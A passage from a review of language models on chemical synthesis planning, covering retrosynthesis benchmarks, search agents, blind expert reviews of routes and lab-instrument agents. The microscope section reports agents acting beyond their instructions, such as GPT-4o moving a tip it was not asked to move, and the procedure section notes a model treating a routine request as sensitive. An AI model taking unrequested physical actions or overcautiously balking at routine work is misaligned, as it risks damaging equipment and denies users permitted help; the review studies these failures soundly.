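| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 307 | 189 | 47.4% | 7.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 235 | 102 | 27.1% | 2.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 18 | 16 | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| Solvent (trained for the task) | 293 | 247 | 63.3% | 9.0% |
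| R³ (trained for the task) | 100 | 77 | 20.2% | 4.0% |

The best general models succeeded on about three molecules in five, on the first attempt and without any training on the test's conventions. Their ranking is not settled, since GPT-5.5 has the highest average, Kimi K3 has more successful routes in total, and Gemini 3.5 Flash does best on the round-trip check. The newest route-planning tests discussed here date from October 2026, so none covers the models released since.

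Some of the differences reflect the test conditions more than chemical skill. GLM-5.2 used an average of 30,500 of its 32,000 tokens per molecule and consulted the catalogue less than once per ten molecules. It probably ran out of tokens before it could submit most of its routes, so its 3.7% score is weak evidence about its chemical skill. Claude Opus 4.8 used only about 3,600 tokens per molecule, which suggests that the limit did not constrain it.

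Solvent also depended heavily on the catalogue. On a separate set of 500 molecules, its success rate was 68.2% with true answers from the catalogue, 39.0% with shuffled answers, and 17.6% with no answers. The shuffled answers listed the right number of compounds as available, but the wrong ones. Solvent had learned to rely on this feedback, so a general model might lose less without it.

### General models against specialised planners

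*URSA* (Zagribelnyy, Ilin et al., July 2026) compared language models with conventional planning systems on new molecules that represent everyday tasks in drug design. The routes to these molecules had not been disclosed, which reduces the risk of contamination. The benchmark scores each route on whether it ends in purchasable materials and whether its reactions look plausible according to a check designed to mimic expert chemists' judgement. The researchers concluded that language models can help with high-level strategy but solve targets less reliably than specialised planners. Nine of the ten authors work at Insilico Medicine, which developed C3LM, so other groups' results are a useful test of both parts of this conclusion.

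RetroBench supports the claim about reliability, but it favors a trained planner. The results from Wang and colleagues are mixed. GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3 matched Solvent and scored three times as high as R³, another language model built for retrosynthesis.

Wang and colleagues compared only Solvent, not the frontier models, with conventional search systems, but results on USPTO-190 allow a rough comparison. In single runs reported in *RetroAgent* (Zhu, Gan and colleagues, 2026), Retro*, a standard search algorithm from 2020, solved 20.5% of the targets, and PDVN, a stronger system from 2023, solved 42.6%. GPT-5.5 solved 54.4% of its 90-molecule sample from the same set, despite having to pass an additional plausibility check. The best general models therefore no longer look weaker than conventional search on first attempts.

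Specialised planners regain their lead when they can keep searching. PDVN solves 92.1% of USPTO-190 with up to 500 calls to its reaction-proposing model. Solvent's score also rises, from 49.0% with one attempt to 97.4% when it can submit routes totalling up to 500 reactions. The frontier models got only one attempt at each molecule, so part of the reliability gap may reflect the difference in number of tries. The checker also wrongly accepts more routes when there are more tries, so Solvent's 97.4% is less impressive than the same score on first attempts would be.

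Older results on Pistachio Hard, which Wang and colleagues collected, give some support to the claim about strategy. A language model that only proposed single reactions inside a standard search algorithm solved at most 5% of the molecules. LLM-Syn-Planner, in which a language model writes complete routes and repeatedly revises the best ones, solved 87%. AOT*, which breaks routes written by DeepSeek-V3 into pieces and searches over them, solved 93%. The models were evidently more useful for sketching a whole route than for proposing single steps. However, LLM-Syn-Planner also looks up known routes as examples, and a conventional system with no language model solved 85%.

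Errors in individual reactions fit the same pattern. *SureRoute*, a September 2026 paper, counted how often a method's top route had competing reactive groups or an implausible mechanism. The rate was 18.9–27.4% for three frontier models and 14.3–19.7% for seven specialised single-step models. SureRoute's own planner had a rate of 4.6%, but this measure favours it because it demotes routes that its software flags for competing groups. In *Rachel*, where a general-purpose model directs the whole plan, two forward-reaction models both recovered the product for 57.4% of the plan's steps, compared with 71.7% for reference routes from patents. Some of the gap is probably because the reference routes resemble the data that forward models usually learn from.

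URSA's conclusion is therefore best supported for individual reactions and for planners with a large search budget. It may also be a reason to combine the two kinds of system. *Training Chemical Plausibility-Aware Large Language Models for Single-Step Retrosynthesis*, an August 2026 paper on the C3LM models, found that its best model and the best conventional models tend to propose different plausible reactions, so a search using both would have more plausible reactions to choose from.

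### How an agent searches for a route

Most search programs store their progress in an AND-OR graph, which contains two kinds of node. A molecule is an OR node, because any one working reaction is enough to make it. A reaction is an AND node, because it needs all its reactants. If *B* is the building-block stock, the rules are:

- molecule *m* is solved if *m* ∈ *B*, or if at least one reaction that makes *m* is solved;
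- reaction *r* is solved if every reactant of *r* is solved.

The search succeeds when the target is solved. The frontier is the set of molecules that still need a reaction, and the planner's main decision is which of them to work on next.

Suppose an agent is planning paracetamol with a stock that contains acetic anhydride and 4-nitrophenol but not 4-aminophenol. At the start, paracetamol is the only molecule on the frontier. In RetroAgent, the system that Zhu and colleagues built, one turn of the search would go like this:

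1. The agent picks a frontier molecule and requests reactions for it. A single-step model, which knows 381,302 reaction templates, returns up to 20 candidates in random order and marks the reactants that are in stock.
2. The agent chooses which candidates to add. Here it might keep two: 4-aminophenol with acetic anhydride, and the rearrangement of an oxime.
3. The program adds both reactions to the graph. It marks acetic anhydride as solved and puts 4-aminophenol and the oxime on the frontier.

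In the next turn, the agent expands 4-aminophenol and chooses to make it from 4-nitrophenol, which is in stock. The program now works upwards. The new reaction is solved, so 4-aminophenol is too. Both reactants of the anhydride reaction are now available, so paracetamol is also solved. The oxime is still open, but paracetamol needs only one working reaction.

In this set-up, the single-step model proposes all the reactions, and the language model chooses where to search and how many alternatives to keep. The language model therefore can't invent impossible reactions, but it also can't use a reaction that the single-step model fails to suggest.

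### How much the search program contributes

*Retro-R1*, from 2025, was an early agent of this kind. Its language model chooses among reactions from a plug-in single-step model and was trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful searches. It solved 55.79% of USPTO-190 in a single run, about nine percentage points above the previous best. RetroAgent followed in July 2026 with a smaller language model (4 billion parameters) and a wider range of actions, including pursuing several reactions at once.

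The table shows the share of USPTO-190 that each planner solves. A budget of 50 or 500 limits the number of calls to the single-step model. Solvent has no single-step model, so the budget instead limits the total number of reactions in the routes it submits.

| Planner | Role of the language model | One run | Budget 50 | Budget 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the top-ranked reaction | None | 19.5% | 19.5% | 19.5% |
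| Retro* | None | 20.5% | 39.0% | 79.5% |
| PDVN | None | 42.6% | 64.7% | 92.1% |
| RetroAgent before training | Steers the search | 4.4% | 15.9% | 16.6% |
| Retro-R1, first version | Steers the search | 50.0% | 64.6% | 84.3% |
| RetroAgent | Steers the search | 53.3% | 58.4% | 85.1% |
| Solvent | Writes the route | 49.0% | 82.1% | 97.4% |

At a budget of 500, Retro*, a conventional search method without a language model, solves 79.5% of targets. RetroAgent, which uses one, solves fewer than six percentage points more, and PDVN does better than both. The language model helps more when the search has to be short. In a single run, RetroAgent's solve rate is over 30 percentage points higher than that of Retro*. Zhu and colleagues note that comparing the methods at equal budgets favours conventional search, which can add up to 50 reactions after each call, while RetroAgent adds 1.7 on average.

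RetroAgent's small language model clearly needed to learn how to search, because its general ability was not enough. Before training, it solved 4.4% of its target molecules in one run, well below the rule of always taking the top-ranked reaction. The model's task was harder than the rule's because it saw the candidates in random order. A frontier model might not need the same training, but Zhu and colleagues did not test this.

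The scaffold also affects performance. When Zhu and colleagues trained the same language model with Retro-R1's simpler set of actions, it solved 45.1% in one run, eight points less than with RetroAgent's actions. Limiting RetroAgent to one reaction at a time lowered its score by 13 points. The single-step model probably has a sizeable effect too. The table's 50.0% for Retro-R1 comes from a version that uses the first of several single-step models, and the figure in Retro-R1's abstract is almost six points higher.

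*DeepRetro*, the system behind the 183 solved targets, runs a template-based search first and uses its language model to propose a reaction only when that search fails. Software then checks that the proposed molecules are valid and stable before the search resumes. The paper reports no USPTO-190 result for the template search alone, so the number of targets that needed the language model, Claude 4 Opus, is unknown. Replacing Claude with DeepSeek R1 lowered the total from 183 to 165, which suggests that the choice of language model accounts for up to 18 targets.

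The comparison with PDVN's 177 is also uneven, because DeepRetro's 183 came from a template search trained on the commercial Pistachio database, while PDVN was trained on US patents. DeepRetro's best result with patent data was 174, slightly below PDVN's. Even if the training data had been the same, chance could easily explain a gap of six targets in 190. DeepRetro's developers see complex natural products such as erythromycin as its main strength, but each of their case studies on these molecules took 6 to 14 runs with guidance from a chemist.

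*RetroPlanner* (October 2026) solves fewer targets in exchange for better routes. Its language model opens several frontier molecules in the same turn and compares candidate routes by plausibility, round-trip consistency and price. With a budget of 50, its solve rate on USPTO-190 was 4.7 points lower than RetroAgent's, but it returned many more alternative routes.

RetroAgent also missed better routes to many of the targets it solved. Of 42 such targets, 79% had a route that was at least as good on all three measures and better on one. For 64%, RetroAgent had already opened the molecules needed for a better route but left them unexplored. A solve-rate benchmark gives full credit to an agent that stops at the first route to the stock, even if it could have found a better one.

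### Can USPTO-190 still separate planners?

With a large budget, PDVN, DeepRetro and Solvent all solve between 92% and 98% of USPTO-190, which leaves little room for improvement. Their results differ by only a few molecules. The older systems still differ widely in single runs, with scores from about 20% to 53%.

Frontier models performed about the same on the 90-molecule sample that Wang and colleagues used, even on single attempts. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each solved 49 molecules, Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each solved 47, and Grok 4.5 solved 45. The same five models differed more on Pistachio Hard, which has longer routes, with scores ranging from 39% to 59%.

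Another weakness of USPTO-190 is that many planners learn from the patent collection that supplied its targets, even when their developers remove the targets themselves. ChEMBL-1000 better tests whether a planner can handle other kinds of molecule. RetroAgent solves 73.8% of it in one run, compared with 60.0% for PDVN, and still leads by almost four percentage points at a budget of 500. On USPTO-190, PDVN was seven points ahead at that budget. The language model's judgments seem to carry over to unfamiliar molecules better than PDVN's learned estimates do.

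Equal budgets are hard to define because planners work in such different ways. Reading 20 suggested reactions and writing a seven-step route are both "search", but they take different amounts of computation and chemical knowledge. *ReTRACE* (2026) compares systems on the same targets but lets each keep its own limits. Retro* returns one route per target, while OpenAI's coding agent Codex has up to 90 minutes. This is closer to how people would use the systems, but it measures each system as a whole, so the language model's contribution is unclear.

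### Where plans break

Zagribelnyy and colleagues describe a scale for the validity of a route. At the lowest level, the text must describe real molecules. At the second, the reactions must connect into a proper route. The third requires selectivity, meaning that each reaction affects only the intended part of the molecule. The fourth requires that the route work in a laboratory. Separately, the user can require that the route end in a particular stock of starting materials.

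Frontier models now mostly pass the lower levels, but weaker models still fail them. Qwen3-8B, a small general model, produced only 13 routes ending in the stock for the 400 molecules that Wang and colleagues used. Early in Solvent's training, many of its answers exceeded the length limit or contained badly formed catalogue requests. These errors were mostly gone after the first round of reinforcement learning, but Solvent's average success rate was still only 23%.

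Routes from the stronger models fail either because they don't reach the stock of starting materials or because they include an implausible reaction, and the balance differs between models. GPT-5.5 failed to reach the stock for 111 of the 400 molecules, and another 39 of its routes contained a reaction that failed the checks. Claude Opus 4.8 reached the stock more often, but 77 of the routes that did so failed the reaction checks. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 118 routes failed in this way, more than failed to reach the stock. Some of the routes that didn't reach the stock probably contained implausible reactions too, so these counts understate the chemical errors.

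Selectivity is harder to assess because automatic checks are weakest there. Morgunov and Batista (2025), in *Procrustean Bed for AI-Driven Retrosynthesis*, found that conventional planners with high solve rates also often propose chemically invalid reactions. *Verification-Guided Retrosynthesis* (2026) compared an automatic checker with expert judgments on 1,000 reactions, of which the experts had accepted 500 and rejected 500. The checker passed 147 of the rejected reactions and rejected 82 of the accepted ones. If those wrong rejections were independent, only about 41% of sound five-step routes would pass.

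This helps to explain why so few routes in the Solvent comparison pass the round-trip check at every step. Even among Solvent's successful routes, only 15% do. Most of the others may contain an error, or the forward model may be unable to predict their reactions. Wang and colleagues therefore treat a failed check as missing evidence, not as proof that the route would fail.

Checking reactions during the search, instead of afterwards, seems to help. *Verification-Guided Retrosynthesis* looked at 251 molecules for which its search had found a route that satisfied a forward-reaction model at every step. A different forward model, not used in the search, accepted 181 of these routes, but only 117 of the first routes to reach the stock for the same molecules. The checked routes averaged 5.1 reactions, compared with 3.8 for the first routes, so some of the shorter routes that a plain search finds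 probably depend on reactions that would not work. The comparison favours the checked search because it includes only molecules on which that search succeeded.

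## What do expert chemists find in routes to unpublished molecules?

A molecule makes a strong test if chemists have spent years making it but haven't published their synthesis. They know which reactions worked on it, which failed and often why, and the synthesis is unlikely to be in the model's training data.

An easier option is to use targets whose syntheses were published after a model's training cut-off, the date at which its training data are supposed to end. Armstrong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used such targets in *Strategy-first synthesis planning for complex natural products*, but they warn that a cut-off doesn't prove the model hasn't seen a synthesis. The published date describes the main body of training text, and developers often add newer material without disclosing it. Training data can also contain hints of an unpublished synthesis, because the same laboratory may have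 published work on related molecules.

### Anthropic's blind test

In November 2026, Kamber reported a test for Anthropic that used four unpublished target molecules. Noah Burns of Stanford, Timothy Newhouse of Yale and Sarah Reisman of Caltech supplied them from their own total syntheses, which are long projects to build a complex molecule from simple starting materials.

| Target | Laboratory | Features that make it difficult | Laboratory's own synthesis | Steps in the models' routes |
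|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDGT-4, a membrane lipid of archaea (single-celled organisms) | Burns | A ring of 68 atoms; 22 stereocentres | Complete | 29–35 |
| Triconnarin D, a natural product | Newhouse | Six stereocentres, three of them all-carbon quaternary centres | Complete | 27–31 |
| An intermediate with two rings | Newhouse | Five adjacent stereocentres | In progress | 10–15 |
| A compound with four rings, structure withheld | Reisman | Ten stereocentres; many oxygen atoms | Nearly complete | 26–29 |

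A stereocentre is an atom, usually carbon, whose attached groups can take two different arrangements in space. A route to a molecule with 22 stereocentres has to produce the right one out of up to 2²², or about 4.2 million, molecules with the same set of bonds. An all-carbon quaternary centre is a carbon atom bonded to four other carbons. It is hard to build because the atom is already crowded when the last bond forms.

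Claude Mythos 5.1 and pre-release versions of Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2 each planned a route to every target. In each run, the model received an image of the target's structure and the same written prompt. The models could run code locally, including RDKit, a standard toolkit for handling molecular structures, but they could not search the internet, the literature or a reaction database. They had one attempt per target, and the runs took 26 to 84 minutes. Nobody edited or selected the results. The professors received the routes labelled A, B and C and did not know which model had written each one.

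### The professors' verdicts

All twelve runs returned a complete route. Burns compared the routes to the first retrosyntheses he would expect from "early-year grad students", and Newhouse put them "at the level of a first-year graduate student". Reisman thought the model could help with the kind of synthesis her group does. Students at that stage know the standard reactions but have rarely completed a long synthesis, so the comparison suggests that the routes are reasonable first drafts that a supervisor would still need to correct.

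In the Burns and Reisman tests, parts of several routes matched chemistry that the groups had used or investigated. The models had no access to this unpublished work, so they produced the matching ideas independently. But groups also investigate ideas that fail, so a match is better evidence that an idea was worth trying than that it would work.

Burns and Reisman doubted some of the steps that the models had listed as most likely to fail. Such a list gives a chemist a place to start checking. But the overlap is only weak evidence that the models can predict where their routes will fail, because a long enough list would include some doubtful steps by chance, and the most damaging mistakes are the ones a model does not list.

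On the Newhouse and Reisman targets, the models kept to reactions with plenty of precedent. Scoring programs such as ChemCensor give high scores to such reactions, but total-synthesis groups often look for an unusual reaction that replaces several ordinary ones. As Kamber acknowledges, these tests do not show whether the models could find one.

The routes to GDGT-4 were also long, which matters because each step loses material. If every step had an 80% yield, 30 consecutive steps would leave 0.12% of the original material, while 15 would leave 3.5%. A real synthesis would lose less material than its total step count suggests, because chemists can make fragments in parallel and join them late.

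One of the twelve routes was for the wrong structure. The models had to work from an image, so a misread drawing is one possible cause. The June 2026 post *Making Claude a chemist* (Kamber, 2026) listed converting drawings into machine-readable structures among the bottlenecks Anthropic was working on, and described retrosynthesis planning as "still being scoped". Software that checks chemical validity would not catch this kind of error, because the wrong molecule can still be valid. A chemist could catch it in seconds by comparing the model's redrawn target with the original.

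### How much twelve routes can show

With so few routes, the rate of serious errors is very uncertain. If the runs were independent, one wrong structure in twelve would be compatible with a true rate from below 1% to almost 40%. Each model also had only one attempt per target, so a difference between two models could be due to chance.

The twelve routes contain about 300 steps in total. Assigning one professor to each target kept the work manageable but left no way to measure how much another expert would have disagreed.

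The blinding prevented the professors from favouring a particular model, but they knew that models had written all the routes. The test included no routes written by students, so the comparison with first-year students rests on the professors' experience, not measurement. Anthropic was also testing its own models. It published unflattering findings, including the wrong structure, but the evidence would be stronger if an outside group repeated the test with models from several companies. The test did not include running any of the routes in a laboratory.

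### A blind comparison with published syntheses

Armstrong and colleagues included human work in their blind comparison, published in August 2026. They tested SynthEx, an agent system built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro preview. SynthEx proposes three competing strategies, each built around a key step, and then works out a full route for each. It writes reactions as edits to the target's atoms and bonds, so it isn't limited to a library of known reaction patterns. On 1,098 natural products with no reported total synthesis, it found complete routes to purchasable materials for 64% when the conventional planner AiZynthFinder helped finish the simpler parts. SynthEx alone found complete routes for 25%, and AiZynthFinder alone for 14%.

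For the expert review, the researchers collected 138 syntheses published after Gemini's stated cut-off of January 2025. SynthEx found a route to 70 of the targets, and the researchers kept the 47 for which a language model judged that SynthEx's strategy matched the published one. Ten chemists from total-synthesis groups then rated 148 key steps from the SynthEx and published routes, giving 1,040 ratings in all. They saw one step at a time, drawn in a uniform style that hid its source, and scored it from 1 to 5 on four qualities.

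The researchers summarized the difference with Cliff's delta:

δ = P(SynthEx step scores higher) − P(published step scores higher)

Here *P* is the probability when one step is drawn at random from each source. A value of 0 means that neither source tends to score higher, and a negative value means that the published steps tend to score higher.

| Quality | δ | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
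| Feasibility | −0.01 | −0.09 to +0.08 |
| Strategic value | −0.14 | −0.21 to −0.03 |
| Elegance | −0.09 | −0.19 to +0.03 |
| Overall quality | −0.09 | −0.14 to +0.01 |

Strategic value, or how much a step advances the whole plan, was the only quality with a clear gap, and the raters disagreed by more than that gap. Raters from one group clearly preferred the published steps, while those from the other two groups showed almost no preference. This disagreement is a reason for caution about Kamber's test, where each verdict depends on one person.

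The near-tie on feasibility is hard to interpret because the published steps had already worked in a laboratory, while SynthEx's steps were only proposals. Raters with perfect judgment would have given all the published steps top marks. The similar scores could therefore mean that most of SynthEx's proposals are sound, or that even experts struggle to tell from a drawing whether a reaction will work.

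The selection of targets also favours a tie, because two routes with the same strategy are likely to have similar key steps. The 47 targets are only about a third of the original 138, so the ratings provide little evidence of how often SynthEx finds a good strategy. They also leave out the routine steps between the key ones, and SynthEx's full routes were often longer than the published ones. The researchers regard the extra length as natural for a first proposal, since chemists usually shorten a synthesis over months of laboratory work.

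SynthEx offers some evidence on whether language models can move beyond well-precedented reactions. About 16% of its steps form a ring, compared with 10% of reactions in US patents. When the researchers gave the products of these ring-forming steps to RetroChimera, a leading single-step model, its first 50 suggestions included SynthEx's reaction only 26% of the time. SynthEx's instruction to choose a bold key step first may partly explain why its routes are less cautious than those in Kamber's test, although the models and targets also differed. Unusual reactions are not necessarily good ones, and the expert reviewers found occasional errors in selectivity and feasibility.

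### What a failed experiment adds

Melonine, a plant alkaloid with five rings, shows why a judge's laboratory experience matters. Jieping Zhu's group at EPFL, the Swiss university where SynthEx was developed, published a total synthesis of it in 2026. During that work, the group had also tried to copy the way the plant is thought to make the molecule. That attempt failed at the crucial reaction, a Mannich cyclization, in which an iminium (a positively charged carbon–nitrogen double bond) reacts with a carbon atom elsewhere in the molecule to close a ring. One ring bumped into the hydrogen atoms on a two-carbon linker, so the reacting ends could not meet.

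SynthEx, working only from melonine's structure, chose the same cyclization as its key step. But it formed the iminium by a different reaction, an aza-Cope rearrangement, which leaves a double bond in the linker. The carbons of the double bond carry fewer hydrogens, which should remove the clash. Zhu, who led the failed experiments, judged this version more likely to work and worth testing. His group had already achieved a similar cyclization on a related molecule.

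A reviewer without Zhu's experience might have approved the original cyclization, which looked good enough on paper for an expert group to try, and might have missed why the change to the linker matters. However, Zhu is a co-author of the SynthEx paper, so his opinion is not independent. Gemini's choice of cyclization may also come partly from its training data, because chemists had proposed in 2021, well before its cut-off, that this step is part of how melonine forms in nature. The detour through the aza-Cope rearrangement is the more interesting part of the proposal.

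Another co-author posed the problem of turning chanoclavine, an ergot alkaloid with three rings, into lysergol, which has four. The team knew of no published solution, and SynthEx received only the two structures. It proposed attaching chlorine to chanoclavine's nitrogen and using light to break that bond. The nitrogen would then pull a hydrogen atom from a distant methyl group, and chlorine would take the hydrogen's place. A base could then join that carbon to the nitrogen, closing the fourth ring, and moving a double bond would complete lysergol.

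The hydrogen would have to move between atoms in positions 1 and 6, which is less common than a transfer between positions 1 and 5. The researchers still consider it plausible because the molecule is rigid and has no hydrogen in the right place for the usual transfer. They expect such a planner to be most valuable for requests like this, since a group stuck near the end of a synthesis has already put a lot of work into its intermediate. Neither this proposal nor the one for melonine has experimental results yet.

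### From paper to the laboratory

Tests of Chematica, an older program that is not a language model, show what a more complete evaluation could look like. In 2020, Chematica planned routes to complex natural products. Bayly (2020), in *Computational Planning of the Synthesis of Complex Natural Products*, explains that earlier programs planned one step at a time and could handle only fairly simple targets. Chematica's developers added causal relationships to its chemical knowledge so it could plan over several steps. According to Chemistry World's *Machine-designed natural product syntheses pass ‘Turing test’ for chemistry*, chemists mostly could not distinguish its routes from human ones, and laboratory work confirmed three of its syntheses.

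SynthEx has passed a similar blind comparison for individual key steps, but it has not passed the laboratory stage. Coscientist's experiments in 2023 showed that a language model could plan reactions that work, but those reactions were single couplings of familiar compounds. A 30-step route may involve intermediates that nobody has handled before.

Vinaya Sathyanarayana and colleagues (2025) had chemists guide DeepRetro as it planned. SynthEx instead uses one language model to criticize each route and another to edit it. In one case, the critic flagged that an acid-sensitive ring would probably not survive a later reaction that needs acid, and the editor changed the route to form the ring last. Over six rounds of edits, the average share of steps that the critic flagged as unworkable fell from about 27% to 6%. But the critic and the editor both run on Gemini and may miss the same errors,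 so the drop does not show that the reactions would work.

Armstrong and colleagues have also published all their routes to the 1,098 natural products in an open collection called SynthAtlas. As chemists make these molecules, the researchers plan to report how closely the real syntheses match the predicted routes. This will give many more comparisons than a panel of professors could, without the cost of running every route. However, a predicted route that differs from the real synthesis may still work. Agreement will also become harder to interpret over time, since chemists may take ideas from the collection and later models may train on it.

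## Can models plan a laboratory procedure step by step?

A route lists the reactions that lead to a molecule, and a procedure explains how to carry them out: how much of each substance to use, what to add first, how long to heat the mixture, how to separate the product (the work-up) and how to check it. These instructions depend on one another, as milling and firing do in making ceramics, so a model can propose a good route and still write a procedure that fails.

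### One preparation with a misplaced zero

Students often make paracetamol in teaching laboratories, using the anhydride route. A small-scale version goes roughly like this:

1. Stir 1.1 grams (10 millimoles) of 4-aminophenol into 10 millilitres of water.
2. Add 1.2 millilitres of acetic anhydride (about 13 millimoles) and warm the mixture for ten minutes.
3. Cool it in ice until crystals form, filter them off and rinse them with a little cold water.
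4. To purify the crystals, dissolve them in 30 millilitres of boiling water, cool the solution in ice and filter again.
5. Dry the crystals, weigh them and check that they melt at about 170 °C.

The order of the steps matters. Water slowly breaks down acetic anhydride, so the 4-aminophenol has to be in the mixture before the anhydride is added. Wet crystals weigh more and melt at a lower temperature than dry ones, so they have to be dried before their weight and melting point are measured.

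Now suppose that step 4 called for 300 millilitres of water. That would be a normal amount for a preparation ten times larger, and the step looks fine on its own. But 10 millimoles of 4-aminophenol can give at most 1.5 grams of paracetamol, and ice-cold water dissolves about 7 grams per litre:

0.3 L × 7 g/L = 2.1 g

All the paracetamol would stay dissolved, so no crystals would form. With 30 millilitres, only about 0.2 grams would be lost. To catch the error, a reader has to connect the volume in step 4 with the weight in step 1.

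### ChemReason-Bench

Zhang and colleagues built ChemReason-Bench to test this kind of dependence. They put the procedure for each reaction into a fixed format with labelled slots, so that a program can check many of the answers automatically, and had people validate the resulting items. The benchmark has six types of task, illustrated here with the paracetamol preparation:

| Task | What the model does | Example |
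|---|---|---|
| Ordering | Picks the right sequence of steps | Does drying come before weighing? |
| Step validation | Judges whether a step is feasible at that point | Can the chemist filter the mixture before cooling it? |
| Condition validation | Judges a temperature, time or other condition | Is ten minutes of warming reasonable? |
| Completion | Writes a missing step | What happens between the first filtration and the drying? |
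| Contrastive choice | Picks the right role for a substance from similar options | Is the water in step 4 a reactant or a solvent? |
| Rationalization | Explains the reason for a step or condition | Why rinse the crystals with cold water? |

*Can Large Language Models Design Chemical Synthesis?*, a summary by Data Party THU, from Tsinghua University's big-data centre, gives results for 18 models. Two models from 2025, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, had overall scores of 70.3 and 65.2. Completion was the hardest task, and GPT-5.2 had the best score on it, 51.7.

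Completion is hard partly because the model has to produce a whole step instead of judging one. It must choose an operation, substances and conditions that all fit the steps before and after. As with the reactions in a route, one wrong detail can make the whole answer wrong. Random guessing can get half of a set of yes-or-no questions right but will almost never produce a complete step, so the gap in scores between completion and the other tasks exaggerates the difference in skill.

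The chemistry-specific models, including ChemLLM, ChemDFM and LlaSMol, did worse than the leading general ones. Data Party THU concludes that exposure to chemical text is not enough to teach procedural reasoning. *ChemLLM* (2024) supports this explanation, as it describes training and testing the model on the same nine kinds of task, all about molecules and reactions. But the chemistry models are also older and much smaller than GPT-5.2, so the comparison can't separate the effects of specialised training, size and age.

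A training experiment gives better evidence that the right examples matter. Zhang and colleagues created a separate set of procedure tasks, over 120,000 according to Data Party THU, and found that training on them improved small models. Data Party THU describes the result for Gemma-2-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, as comparable to leading closed systems, but Zhang and colleagues report a remaining gap to the strongest models.

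In biology, *BioProBench* found a similar divide between understanding procedures and reasoning about them. The benchmark has over 550,000 tasks built from 27,000 human-written protocols. The ten models tested generally understood the protocols well but did significantly worse on the harder tasks.

Writing an entire procedure from a reaction leaves room for more basic mistakes. *A Scientific Reasoning Model for Organic Synthesis Procedure Generation* (2025), which introduces the specialised model QFANG, gives two examples from general models. Qwen3-Max kept repeating its reasoning as it tried to work out a molecule's structure from its notation. Phi-4-reasoning was asked for a procedure to oxidize an alcohol with manganese dioxide, but it described a different reaction using benzoyl chloride and pyridine. It also mistook the routine request for a sensitive one. QFANG's developers picked these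 cases to show why a specialised model was needed, so the examples illustrate how general models fail but not how often.

### Running a real microscope

AFMBench consists of 100 tasks on a real atomic force microscope, where a model's mistakes can have physical effects, unlike in a written test. The microscope moves a fine tip on a flexible arm (the cantilever) across a surface to measure its height and friction. *Automated Atomic Force Microscopy Using Large Language Models* introduced the benchmark at a 2024 workshop. *Evaluating large language model agents for automation of atomic force microscopy* (Mandal, Soni and colleagues, October 2025) reported the full results.

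The models worked through an assistant called AILA, in which a planner passes each job to one of two agents. The first looks up the microscope's documentation and writes Python code to control the instrument. The second adjusts the image settings and analyses the images. If the code fails, AILA reads the error message and tries again, up to 20 times. A basic task might involve changing one imaging setting, and an advanced one capturing an image and calculating the surface's roughness. Each model attempted every task three times, and researchers checked the results by hand.

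All four models date from 2024. The table gives errors as a share of each model's 300 trials.

| Model | Trials with an error | Main causes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.0% | Faulty code (21.7%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51.6% | Job sent to the wrong agent (28.3%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60.6% | Faulty code (32.0%) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.6% | Faulty code (32.0%); job sent to the wrong agent (27.3%) |

GPT-4o's success rate was 65%. Its success and error rates don't add up to 100% because the success rate is an average score that gives half credit for partly correct answers.

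Tasks that combined several skills were much harder. GPT-4o scored 88.3% on tasks that needed only the documentation and 33.3% on those that needed only image analysis. If the two skills were independent, it should have scored about 29% on tasks that needed both (0.883 × 0.333), but it scored 23.3%. For tasks that needed documentation and calculation, the same estimate is 50%, but it scored 36.7%. Combining skills seems to add some difficulty beyond that of the individual skills, but these figures are imprecise because only 26 tasks combined them.

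The models also did things that nobody had asked for, which Mandal and colleagues call "sleepwalking". In one case, GPT-4o was asked to change the cantilever but also moved the tip, which could have damaged it. Körner's University of Jena article, *The autonomous microscope*, gives the example of an agent that takes images when the user requested only a calibration. GPT-4o made errors in following instructions in 5.7% of its trials. As a precaution, Mandal and colleagues had withheld the documentation for the riskiest operations, such as laser alignment and factory calibration.

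Claude 3.5 Sonnet had led earlier question-answering tests in materials science, but GPT-4o did much better on the microscope tasks in AFMBench. Claude's most common error was sending a job to the wrong agent, which has little to do with knowledge of materials. The researchers got similar results when they connected Claude to the tools through a different framework, so AILA's original software probably did not cause its weaker performance. Still, one reversal among four models is weak evidence of how well question answering predicts planning in general.

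AILA also completed five longer experiments with GPT-4o, including one that measured friction on graphite at six settings and plotted the results. In another, it used a conventional optimization algorithm, supplied as a tool, to tune the microscope's feedback controls over 45 images until the forward and backward scans closely matched. This reliance on the algorithm fits the view in the review *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) that much of the autonomy in such laboratories comes from calibrated instruments, schedulers and built-in error handling.

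### Newer models on simulated instruments

Later tests have mostly used simulated instruments, which are cheaper and can't break. In July 2026, however, *Experiment automation agents* (Du, Luo and colleagues) demonstrated a system at a real imaging beamline. The software can either let the agent run the whole procedure or follow a fixed routine and call the model only at certain points.

*LabOSBench* (Zou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could operate eight simulated instruments through a web browser, using screenshots and on-screen controls. To record an X-ray diffraction pattern, for example, an agent has to select and load a sample, power up the instrument, set the angles, step size and scan rate, run the scan and save the result. GPT-5.5 passed an average of 73% of individual subtasks, compared with 92% for people, but completed only 26% of whole workflows.

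Zou and colleagues attribute this drop to accumulating errors, but the results for individual instruments are harder to explain this way. On the X-ray simulator, GPT-5.5 passed 62.5% of the eight subtasks when it attempted them separately. If its chances at each step were independent, it would complete the workflow only about 2% of the time (0.625⁸ ≈ 0.02), but it completed six of ten attempts. On the scanning electron microscope, it passed 83% of the subtasks but never completed the workflow, which could happen if it almost always failed a single step. GPT-5.5 was weakest at activating and aligning instruments, where it passed half the subtasks, so fixing a few specific weaknesses might help more than making every step slightly more reliable.

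*Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (Cai, Cheng and colleagues, November 2026) tests agents that control instruments through code. It turns 37 real experiments, mostly on quantum materials and surfaces, into virtual instruments that return the recorded measurements. For example, an agent might have to measure a superconductor's voltage at different currents and temperatures, then use the curves to find a transition temperature. The test covered ten combinations of model and agent software, with five attempts per task.

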